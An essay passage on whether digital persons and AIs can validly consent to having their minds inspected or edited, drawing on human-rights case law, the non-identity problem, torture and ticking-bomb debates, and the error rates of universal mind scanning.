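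Konstantin Markin was a radio intelligence operator in the Russian armed forces, which gave servicewomen three years' parental leave but refused it to him. In *Konstantin Markin v. Russia* (2012), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that this was discrimination. According to a summary on Lexploria, the judges held that he had not waived his right to equal treatment by signing a military contract. Markin could have chosen another career, but a digital person who rejected the terms of her creation would have no alternative.

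Both judgments concern discrimination, and neither establishes that a person also cannot waive freedom of thought. A government could argue that racial discrimination harms a whole group, while one person's agreement to inspection affects only her. That argument fails if every digital person has to agree, because an entire class of people would then lack a right that everyone else has, which is close to what the Court condemned in Ostrava.

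### Whether anyone can waive an absolute right

Slavery is the clearest example of something nobody can validly consent to. When states drafted Article 8 of the ICCPR, some delegates suggested banning only "involuntary" servitude. Others objected that no one should be able to contract into bondage, and the drafters left the word out. John Stuart Mill gave the usual reason in 1859, that people who sell themselves use their freedom once, to end it. Even someone who would allow voluntary slavery for a fixed term could oppose lifelong contracts, because people misjudge what will suit them.

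Article 7 bans torture and degrading treatment without mentioning consent, and specifically bans medical or scientific experiments on people who have not freely consented. A volunteer in a drug trial therefore waives nothing, because the experiment does not infringe the right. But torturing a prisoner would be unlawful even if the prisoner had agreed to it in writing.

It is less clear whether consent can stop treatment from being degrading. In 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began earning money by letting customers in discotheques throw him a short distance onto an air bed. He wore protective gear and wanted to do it. A mayor banned one of the events, and France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the ban in 1995 because the spectacle offended human dignity. Wackenheim argued before the Human Rights Committee in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002)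 that the ban itself was an affront to his dignity, since there was no work in France for people like him and dignity consists in having a job.

He lost, but the Committee decided only that the ban was not discriminatory, and did not rule that dignity can never be waived. It had rejected his privacy claim because he had never raised it in the French courts. It accepted that the ban covered only people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown, and that France needed the ban to protect public order, which involved considerations of dignity. The decision therefore allows a state to sometimes override a person's consent to protect dignity, but does not require it to.

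The commentary *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as an example of the tension between human rights based on dignity and those based on agency. If the chemist's rights exist to protect her agency, she should be able to open her mind to whomever she likes. But if they express her standing as a rational being, she may not be entitled to sell that standing.

The two situations also differ in who benefits from the consent. France overrode Wackenheim's choice in order to protect him from other people. A government that relied on the terms of the chemist's creation would have written the contract itself, and would be using her choice to free itself from a duty it owed her.

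### One reading and a permanent surrender

The chemist can allow a single reading of her mind without waiving any right. The ban on forced disclosure leaves her free to reveal her own thoughts, and Shaheed objects to modification only when it lacks free and informed consent. If she asks a doctor to check her memory for damage or to remove a phobia, she is exercising authority over her own mind.

A person's permanent surrender of freedom of thought makes a difference only once she changes her mind. Until then, officials can rely on her present consent. If she later refuses and they read her mind anyway, they are compelling her, and her signature is evidence only of what she wanted years earlier. She also could hardly have signed with full knowledge of the facts, because she was agreeing to reveal thoughts she had not yet had. Similarly, under freedom of religion, a man who swears at twenty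 to stay in a church for life may still leave it at forty, and the state may not hold him to his oath.

The law sometimes lets an earlier decision override a later one. In some countries, people with recurring mental illness can instruct doctors to treat them during a crisis even if they refuse at the time. But these instructions normally apply only while the patient is unable to decide, so they do not support terms that would override the chemist while she was thinking clearly.

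Permanent permission to edit a digital person would be worse than permanent permission to inspect her, because officials could remove her wish to withdraw her consent. She might then renew it every year, but the renewals would not show that she had agreed freely.

### The argument that nobody is worse off

Before a digital person first runs, there may be nobody who can agree to anything. A government could reply that she has no grounds for complaint, because she would not otherwise exist.

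Philosophers have debated this argument using an example from Gregory Kavka, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. A couple signs a contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand the child over to him at birth, as a slave, for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused the contract, any child they had would probably have come from a different egg and sperm, so this child would never have existed.

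Parfit raised the same difficulty with a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. It seems that she should wait, for the child's sake, but if she waits several years she will have a different child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Applied to a digital person, the argument runs as follows:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
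2. Without the terms, this digital person would never have existed.
3. Her life is worth living, even under inspection.
4. So the terms do not make her worse off.
5. They do not make anyone else worse off either.
6. Therefore, it is not wrong to create her on these terms.

The second premise is much weaker for an emulation than for Kavka's child. A company could start the same file on the same day with or without inspection, and the same person would wake up. Only government policy could make her existence depend on the terms, and the government could change that policy. The premise is stronger for an AI whose willingness to be inspected is part of its design, because an AI without that trait might be a different individual.

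In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) rejects the first premise. His example is a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. This can be wrong even if she ends up no worse off, because the decision was hers. Bales also agrees with Kavka that the couple in Kavka's example acts wrongly, and draws on Doran Smolkin's explanation. Smolkin holds, roughly, that creating people wrongs them if their lives lack a central good needed for flourishing, and he counts autonomy as one of these goods.

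Some philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin argues that creating a person whose life is worth living is not wrong in such cases, and that we think otherwise because a poor quality of life usually means that someone has made a person worse off. But many people still condemn the couple with that distinction clearly in mind. Other philosophers judge an outcome by its total well-being, whoever exists in it. They can criticise the terms if a happier person could have existed instead, but they might have to approve of the terms if inspection reassured a government enough to allow a billion more digital persons.

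Even if every premise were true, the argument would excuse only the decision to create her. Each later inspection is a separate act, done to someone who already exists and would be better off without it. The wealthy man in Kavka's example could free the child at any time, and he cannot defend himself by pointing out that the child exists only because of the contract.

This also separates the creators' responsibility from the state's. Bales thinks that parents who have a child in an extremely repressive society are not necessarily acting wrongly, partly because they don't intend the child to have servile desires. A company that started a digital person under a compulsory inspection law might have a similar excuse, although Bales doubts that anyone has a right to create AIs comparable to the right to have children. The legislators who imposed the inspections would not have this excuse.

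### Consent that someone has designed

A state could avoid later refusals by allowing the creation only of minds that would never refuse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even AIs as capable as a human adult if someone has engineered that consent. They add that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

Copying can produce near-universal consent without anyone designing a mind to agree. A company might ask 10,000 emulated people to accept lifelong inspection, and 9,999 might refuse. It could then copy the one who agreed a million times, run only those copies, and truthfully report that every digital person it runs has consented. That person's consent might be sincere, but it would be no evidence that the terms were fair.

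A common test of whether a desire is a person's own is whether she endorses it on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a designer could probably build in that endorsement too. They describe minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, along with a further preference for having that wish. An AI built to want inspection could likewise be built to want to have that desire, so asking it to reflect might only confirm what its designer had chosen.

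Bales examines a more extreme case, an AI that desires only to serve human beings. He makes the case as favourable as he can by supposing that the AI is happy, never has to do anything immoral, and may leave at any time, though it never will. He still thinks that creating it would impair its autonomy, partly because all its desires would derive from someone else's. For example, it would want to vacuum only because a human wanted a clean room.

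He also draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines a dean hypnotising Beth, a relaxed student, until she is as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two now have much the same psychology, but only Ann seems autonomous, so autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have their desires. For a being that has just come into existence, Mele seems to treat a desire as compelled if the being is practically unable to shed it.

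Steve Petersen has defended willing servitude by arguing that every human desire has causes the person did not choose, and that people have bred labradors to enjoy retrieving without obviously wronging them. Bales accepts part of this. He doubts that his own autonomy would be impaired if a god had designed him, and he rejects Maciej Musiał's view that deliberately choosing an AI's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. But he replies that labradors have much simpler minds and many desires unconnected with human wishes. Bostrom and Shulman also think that designing an AI's motivations is not generally wrong. Both Petersen and Bales end by admitting they may be mistaken.

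An AI that accepts inspection need not be a servant. It might write novels, argue about politics and care little for what humans want, so most of Bales's objection would not apply to it. Its one designed preference, to accept inspection, could even be authentic, like a naturally open person's lack of interest in privacy. But if the AI cannot lose that preference, its agreement means little, because consent is a safeguard only when the person could have refused. The AI could be autonomous in most of its life and still be unable to give a valid waiver for inspection.

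### Before uploading, before forking and by design

The value of an agreement to inspection depends on who gives it and whom it binds. The table compares a human who agrees before becoming an emulation, an instance that agrees on behalf of its future forks, and an AI built to agree.

| Question | Human before uploading | Instance before forking | AI built to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone exist who could refuse? | Yes | Yes, but not yet as separate forks | No |
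| Was the agreement informed? | Partly, since she has never been digital | Yes, if she has already experienced inspection | Possibly |
| Was it free? | Depends on her alternatives | Depends on whether she could decline to fork | Doubtful |
| Whom does it bind? | Her later self, if she survives uploading | Each fork | The AI itself |

A healthy woman who agrees to give up freedom of thought before uploading has the strongest claim to have chosen freely, because she can stay as she is. A dying woman is much less free to refuse. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), the European Court found that a butcher had not freely waived his right to a trial when he paid a settlement to stop the authorities from closing his shop. A government could reply that it did not cause the woman's illness and is offering her extra years of life. But the same would be true of a surgeon who alone could save her, and the surgeon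 could not demand her lifelong servitude in return.

An instance that agrees for her forks is partly in the position of the Roma parents, who signed for their children. But a new fork remembers agreeing and still has the same reasons, so the original's consent is good evidence of what the fork wants at first. That evidence weakens as the fork develops. It is also weaker if the original exempted herself by agreeing to inspection only of the instance on the second machine, because she may have been giving up someone else's privacy. If inspection would apply equally to everyone who continued from her, she had a reason to take the terms seriously.

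The AI built to agree may understand the terms better than either of the others, and it is the only one for which the non-identity argument has much force. But its agreement is the weakest of the three, because its builder decided in advance that it would agree.

### Conditions for a more defensible waiver

The most important condition is that a digital person can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal would stop all future inspection and editing, and the state could not respond by switching her off or cutting the computing power she needs to think. Officials also could not weaken her ability to withdraw, including through edits that make refusal harder.

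She should also have had a real alternative, such as starting without inspection but with stricter controls on her dealings with laboratories. These controls would have to respond to a genuine risk. If they were designed to make life without inspection unbearable, they would be forcing her to accept inspection.

A waiver would be more informed if it covered one specified question for a fixed period. Someone independent of the digital person's creator could explain it to her and ask her again after she had lived for a while without inspection. This would help most with forks and newly created AIs, whose first agreement should count least.

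An AI's designer would also have to leave it able to refuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that AIs should be free to explore values other than those we might impose on them. An independent body could test for this by asking many instances, after they had led different lives, whether they accept the terms. If none ever refused, even when the terms were plainly bad for them, their consent should count for very little.

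These conditions would also make the waiver much less useful to the police, because a digital person planning to build a weapon could withdraw it first. Officials could not treat every withdrawal as a sign of guilt without burdening people who withdrew only for privacy. They would therefore mostly read the minds of people who had no plans to hurt anyone.

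## Whether preventing a catastrophe can justify an exception

If digital persons can withdraw their consent at any time, a government that wants to find dangerous designs will have to look for them without consent. It would probably argue, as people have long argued in defense of torture, that no right should protect one person if a great many people would die as a result.

### The ticking-bomb argument

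Suppose police have caught a man who planted a bomb in a city, and he will not say where it is. The argument for torturing him runs as follows:

1. The bomb will kill many people unless the police find it in time.
2. The prisoner knows where it is.
3. Torture will make him reveal the location in time, and nothing else will.
4. Torturing one guilty man is a lesser evil than letting many innocent people die.
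5. Therefore, the police may torture him.

A government could adapt this argument to the emulated chemist by saying that her weapon could kill a great many people, that only an inspection would reveal the design, and that reading one mind is a lesser evil than a mass killing. This version may seem easier to accept because an inspection need not hurt. But unlike the prisoner, who has already planted a bomb, the chemist has not decided to do anything. Officials also would not know about her design until they had inspected her mind, whereas the police already know they have the right man.

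Courts have answered this argument in cases about torture, but have never had to do so in a case about freedom of thought. The ICCPR and the European Convention make both the ban on torture and the protection of freedom of thought absolute.

### A threat in a Frankfurt police station

In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured an eleven-year-old boy into his flat in Frankfurt and suffocated him. He then demanded a million euros from the boy's parents. After police arrested him at the airport, he told them that other kidnappers were holding the boy in a hut by a lake (*Gäfgen v. Germany*, European Court of Human Rights, 2010).

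Early the next morning, Frankfurt's deputy police chief, Daschner, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. If the threat failed, a specialist would inflict the pain under medical supervision. Daschner's department heads had repeatedly opposed the plan and suggested confronting Gäfgen with the boy's family instead. About ten minutes after the threat, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body. The boy had been dead for four days, though Daschner had believed he might still be alive.

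A Frankfurt court convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting it. The judges rejected a defence of necessity because German law allows no exceptions to the protection of human dignity and does not weigh it against other interests. But they imposed only suspended fines of €3,600 and €10,800, since both men had wanted to save a child and had acted under extreme pressure. Daschner later became head of a police department for technology and logistics.

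The Grand Chamber of the European Court found that the threat was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to be torture. It accepted that the police had acted to save a life and held that this made no difference. It also called the fines "almost token" and thought Daschner's later appointment cast doubt on how seriously Germany had taken the breach. The judges divided eleven to six, according to ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010), but they did not disagree about whether the ban has exceptions. Oette, in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, notes that the German courts and both parties had already agreed that it has none.

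Gäfgen's murder conviction stood. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* explains that the Grand Chamber found his trial fair because the German courts had excluded the confessions he made under threat, even though they admitted physical evidence found through them. By analogy, a ban on inspecting minds would not necessarily stop a state from using what an unlawful inspection had uncovered.

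Daschner had also told an officer to obtain a "truth serum". This is the closest the case comes to inspecting a mind, since a drug might have made Gäfgen talk without pain. German law forbids interrogators to use drugs or hypnosis, even if the suspect agrees. But nobody gave Gäfgen the drug, and the European judges treated it only as part of the threat, so they did not have to decide whether a painless method would also have been inhuman.

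### The Israeli necessity defence

Israel's security service used to interrogate terrorism suspects under written directives that allowed "moderate physical pressure". Interrogators shook suspects violently or tied them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played. The state argued that Israeli criminal law already permitted this, because it excuses an act that is immediately necessary to save life.

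In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel held that the necessity defence cannot authorise general rules allowing interrogators to use physical force, because the defence concerns a person who improvises in response to an unpredictable event. If the state wanted interrogators to have that power, parliament would have to legislate.

The judges left a possible defence for an interrogator prosecuted for using force. They were prepared to assume it could apply when a bomb was set to explode in several weeks, if the danger was certain and nothing else could prevent it. The attorney general could also publish guidelines on when he would not prosecute. One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, wanted to suspend the ruling for a year so that the state would not be "helpless" in a real emergency.

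The Supreme Court of Israel later widened the necessity defence in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018). In 2012 interrogators suspected that Firas Tbeish, a member of Hamas, knew about a hidden store of weapons and a planned attack. They used undisclosed "special means" on him, and he gave information that led them to weapons. He said they had beaten him and forced him into painful positions, which the interrogators largely denied. The court found that he had not proved torture and that the necessity defence covered what the interrogators had done. Nobody knew when an attack would happen, and one judge acknowledged that this was not a classic ticking-bomb case.

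The judges also upheld internal guidelines on how interrogators should consult their superiors before using special means. They argued that senior officers would restrain interrogators, and the state said that such cases were a tiny percentage of the total. Both points may be right, but a defence meant for improvised acts now had a written procedure, and the attorney general had accepted the defence without opening a criminal investigation.

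The UN's expert on torture found that none of 1,680 complaints against Israel's intelligence services had led to an indictment, according to OHCHR, the UN's human rights office. The count does not show how many complaints were well founded, but without an indictment, no interrogator had to prove necessity to a criminal court. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture also objected that the necessity defence can exempt officials from criminal responsibility, according to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*.

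### Torture warrants and the replies to them

In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed that officials should have to obtain a warrant from a judge before torturing a suspect. He argued that officials who faced a real ticking bomb would use torture even if it was illegal, so the only choice was whether they did it secretly or openly. The warrant would allow only methods that caused pain without lasting injury, such as pushing a sterilised needle under the fingernails, and prosecutors could not use the suspect's answers against him. Dershowitz said he opposed torture in principle and expected warrants to reduce it, because judges would refuse weak requests and there would be a record of who was responsible.

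The philosopher Henry Shue conceded in 1978 that torture might be justified in a case exactly like the ticking-bomb example, though he wanted it to remain illegal. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) he largely withdrew the concession. The example assumes that the police have the right man, that he promptly tells the truth, and that they never torture anyone again. It also leaves out the organisation needed to give torturers the training and practice that make them competent. Because of that need, a state cannot keep torture in reserve for one perfect case.

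In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), the legal philosopher David Luban also criticised the ticking-bomb example for its false certainty. Officials usually have someone who may know something about a plot that may exist. Luban asked whether they may torture nine people for a one per cent chance of saving a thousand, if that chance counts as saving ten. He doubted that torture warrants would help much, because a government that accepts torture will tend to appoint judges who accept it too.

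The Frankfurt case supports Shue and Luban. Daschner had the right man and got a true answer, but the child he hoped to save was already dead. A judge might have listened to the department heads who opposed Daschner, but might also have shared his mistaken hope and signed the warrant.

Jeremy Waldron was more concerned with the effect on other laws. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), he described the ban on torture as an archetype, a rule that represents a wider principle. Here the principle is that the law does not rule people through brutality. Judges draw on it when they decide lesser questions, such as how roughly police may handle a suspect. If the law allowed exceptions to the ban, the case against lesser abuses would also weaken.

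A ban on reading minds might similarly come to support other legal protections. If the state may search the chemist's memory, it is harder to explain why it may not demand her diary. But courts have rarely relied on freedom of thought, so an exception to it would damage existing law less than an exception to the ban on torture would.

### How inspection differs from torture

Some of these replies are weaker against inspecting a digital person's mind than against torturing a prisoner. A tortured prisoner may lie, but an inspector does not rely on what anyone chooses to say. Shue pointed out that a victim who knows nothing cannot end the torture by complying, whereas a digital person with no weapon design could pass the scan if it worked properly. Inspectors would also not have to practise cruelty to become good at their work.

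Inspection might also reveal a threat that nobody suspected. Police have no reason to torture anyone until they know about a bomb, but a scan could find a design before anyone knew to look for it. That partly answers the objection about false certainty, because officials would not need to be certain of anything before they looked.

Mind reading that needs no prior suspicion removes the limits that make the ticking-bomb example persuasive. The example concerns one guilty man in a single emergency, whereas this method works best when used on everyone, so the state would routinely read innocent people's minds. The Israeli judges' reasoning counts heavily against calling this necessity, since officials would plan a universal scan long in advance and repeat it in circumstances they already understood.

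Once the prisoner reveals where the bomb is, the police can defuse it, but the chemist would still know how to make her weapon after officials had read her design. To stop her from making it, they would also have to watch, confine or edit her, and the government would have to justify those measures as well as the painless search.

The torture cases therefore help her only indirectly. They show that judges can uphold an absolute right even when the police believe a child's life depends on violating it. But a scan she never felt would probably not be severe enough to count as inhuman treatment, so she would still have to rely on freedom of thought.

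### Threshold deontology

Many philosophers reject both the view that only consequences matter and the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Threshold deontology, a position between the two, holds that a moral constraint applies even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm, but is overridden once enough is at stake. Ligthart and colleagues observe that the usual methods of defending rights favour exceptions of this kind.

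Michael Moore defended this position in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article on the Israeli interrogations. He later compared the threshold to a dam, behind which water can rise a long way before it spills over. If the threshold for reading someone's mind were 5,000 lives, it would be wrong to do it to save 4,999 people but permissible to save 5,000.

Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objected that any such number is arbitrary and that it is strange for one extra life to change so much. A defender can reply that many real distinctions lack precise boundaries. Some men are plainly bald, even though no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. The law also routinely draws somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits.

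Risk is a harder problem for this view. A threshold of 5,000 lives is fairly clear if 5,000 people will certainly die, but the chemist's weapon will probably never kill anyone. One option is to count expected deaths, the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people then counts as 8,000 deaths, which is over the threshold. But anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can then justify an exception on very little evidence. Requiring a high probability avoids this result, but it would forbid officials to act against a disaster that was unlikely in any one year but almost inevitable over a century.

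### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom gave the best reason to worry about disasters of that kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb with a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, cities would not last long.

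His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing individual crimes and at acting together. He treats this as an open question but thinks nobody can be confident it is false. One protection he considers is constant surveillance of everyone through cameras and microphones worn around the neck. He recognises that a despot could use such a system to stay in power indefinitely.

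Digital persons would make the hypothesis more worrying, because very many fast thinkers could be making discoveries at once. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to speed up innovation dramatically and make means of global destruction widely available. They suggest that institutions able to regulate dangerous innovations may have to exist early in the transition. This argument supports mass inspection better than the ticking bomb case does, because it does not depend on knowing about a particular threat.

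But Bostrom's necklace monitors what people do, and somebody still has to build a physical weapon. For these weapons, the hypothesis is a stronger argument for closely controlling materials, laboratories and factories than for reading minds. It supports reading minds more directly when the threat is a harmful program, which requires no physical construction. The state could screen the chemist's outgoing messages for such a program, but she might be able to disguise it as something harmless.

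### A million false alarms

Suppose that 100 out of a billion digital persons have designed a weapon, and that a very accurate scan detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

It would find 99 of the 100 designers, but it would also flag 0.1 per cent of the other 999,999,900 people, or about a million. Only one in roughly 10,100 flagged people would have designed a weapon.

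A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but only if its errors are independent of the first scan's. If they are, and it has the same error rates, it clears all but about 1,000 of the innocent people. However, some innocent people, such as those who work on antidotes, may have thoughts that resemble a weapon design. If they made up a tenth of the false alarms and failed every check, about 100,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion.

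| Stage | Designers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 99 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| Second check, independent errors | 98 | About 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Second check, a tenth always fail | 98 | About 100,900 | 1 in 1,030 |

To tell a weapon from an antidote, the second check would probably have to read much more of each person's reasoning than the first. The state would then reduce its errors by intruding more deeply on a million innocent people. It would also have to repeat the scan, because people keep having new thoughts. If it scanned daily and the errors were independent, nearly two in three people would face at least one false alarm within 1,000 days.

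False alarms alone do not settle the question, because scanning might also save many lives. Suppose each designer's weapon is as risky as the chemist's, with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. That makes 100 expected deaths for each designer, or 10,000 in total. If officials could stop every designer they found, the first scan would prevent 9,900 expected deaths, with about 100 false alarms for each death prevented. Many people would accept a false alarm to save someone's life, at least if officials cleared it up quickly and apologised.

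The scanning policy as a whole easily passes a threshold of 5,000 lives, but no single reading does. Reading one randomly chosen mind saves on average about a hundred-thousandth of a life, and even reading the chemist's saves only 100. Someone who thinks each person has a separate claim against intrusion will judge the readings one by one and forbid them all, while someone who judges the policy as a whole will allow it. Threshold deontology does not by itself settle which way to count.

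### The duty to protect life

The people a weapon might kill also have rights. Article 6 of the ICCPR and Article 2 of the European Convention require states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. Justice Kedmi relied on a similar duty when he argued that Israel could order exceptional interrogation methods in a real emergency.

The European Court set out the usual test in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). Police breach the duty if they knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate criminal threat to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. In *Tagayeva v Russia* (2017), which concerned the Beslan school siege, the Court applied the duty to the wider public because officials had specific information that an attack was coming. Neither case fits the chemist well, since she has planned no attack and officials know nothing about her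 until they inspect her.

A state that refuses to inspect minds because Article 18 forbids it does not breach its legal duty to later victims, though their relatives might argue that a state able to read every mind should have known of the danger. The duty covers only steps within the state's lawful powers, and the judges in *Osman* stressed that police must respect other people's rights. *Gäfgen* confirms this priority, since the police could not lawfully threaten a suspect even to save a child.

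That may seem a poor answer to a grieving family, because it depends on the assumption that violating someone's rights is worse than failing to save someone else. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made the same assumption in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner before it hit a target. The court objected that the state would be using the innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others, but it would have allowed the shooting if only the attackers were on board. A universal scan would also use innocent people to protect others, but it would not kill them, so the court's reasoning applies much less strongly to a brief search.

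### Three ways a state could respond

The ICCPR currently requires states to refuse any exception. Its drafters plainly had disasters in mind, since Article 4(2) keeps Article 18 in force even when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. Under a clear ban, officials also have no reason to build systems for inspecting thoughts. However, people may die whom an exception could have saved. The ban also does not specify how to treat an official who breaks the law to stop a particular person they are convinced is about to release a weapon.

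Another response is to write an exception into law, which for freedom of thought would require amending the treaty. A statute could name the weapons that officials may look for, require independent approval, and expire unless legislators renewed it. It could also compensate anyone wrongly flagged. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs restricted for public safety may be owed compensation, perhaps after the most dangerous period has passed. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to digital persons who were never dangerous.

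An exception written into statute has the advantage that everyone can see it and argue about it. But if it required evidence against a particular person, it would miss the chemist, just as an ordinary warrant would. To catch the chemist, it would have to let officials inspect everybody.

The remaining response is to keep the ban and excuse some of the officials who break it. Shue argued in 1978 that a torturer who believes the act is justified should have to defend it publicly, like someone who commits civil disobedience. An official who read the chemist's mind would likewise have to report it, stand trial and persuade a court that nothing else could have prevented a disaster. Germany came close to this when it convicted Daschner but punished him lightly. The approach is weaker if prosecutors accept the excuse before any trial, as in Israel.

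An excuse could cover one inspection of one person but not a universal scan, because nobody could claim to have improvised the scan. Engineers would have to write the software, and officials connect it to a billion minds, long before any particular emergency.

### If the danger never ended

Bostrom and Shulman write that some AIs may need close surveillance during "some phases" of the transition to machine intelligence, which suggests that the need might pass. But it might not pass in a vulnerable world, because people cannot forget on demand how to make a cheap weapon, and digital persons would keep discovering new ones.

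The excuse would be the first response to fail, because an official cannot plead an extraordinary emergency every day. The Israeli courts have already dealt with a threat that lasted for decades, and an improvised defence acquired written procedures in less than twenty years. A statutory exception would last longer, but legislators would renew it every time it expired. Digital persons would then have a qualified right to freedom of thought, even if the treaty called it absolute.

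Whether a complete ban on interfering with thought could survive depends on how well the state could control danger outside the mind. Suppose there are always 100 designers, each with a one-in-10,000 chance every year of using a weapon that would end civilisation. The risk of disaster is then about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. Few societies that believed these figures would keep an absolute rule.

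If message screening, control of materials and better defences stopped 95 per cent of attempts, the risk over a century would fall to about 5 per cent without anyone reading a mind. Adding the two-stage scan would reduce it to roughly 0.1 per cent if officials could stop everyone they found. That further reduction is still a large benefit when everyone's life is at stake, but the state would have to read every digital mind for a hundred years and never use what it learned for any other purpose.
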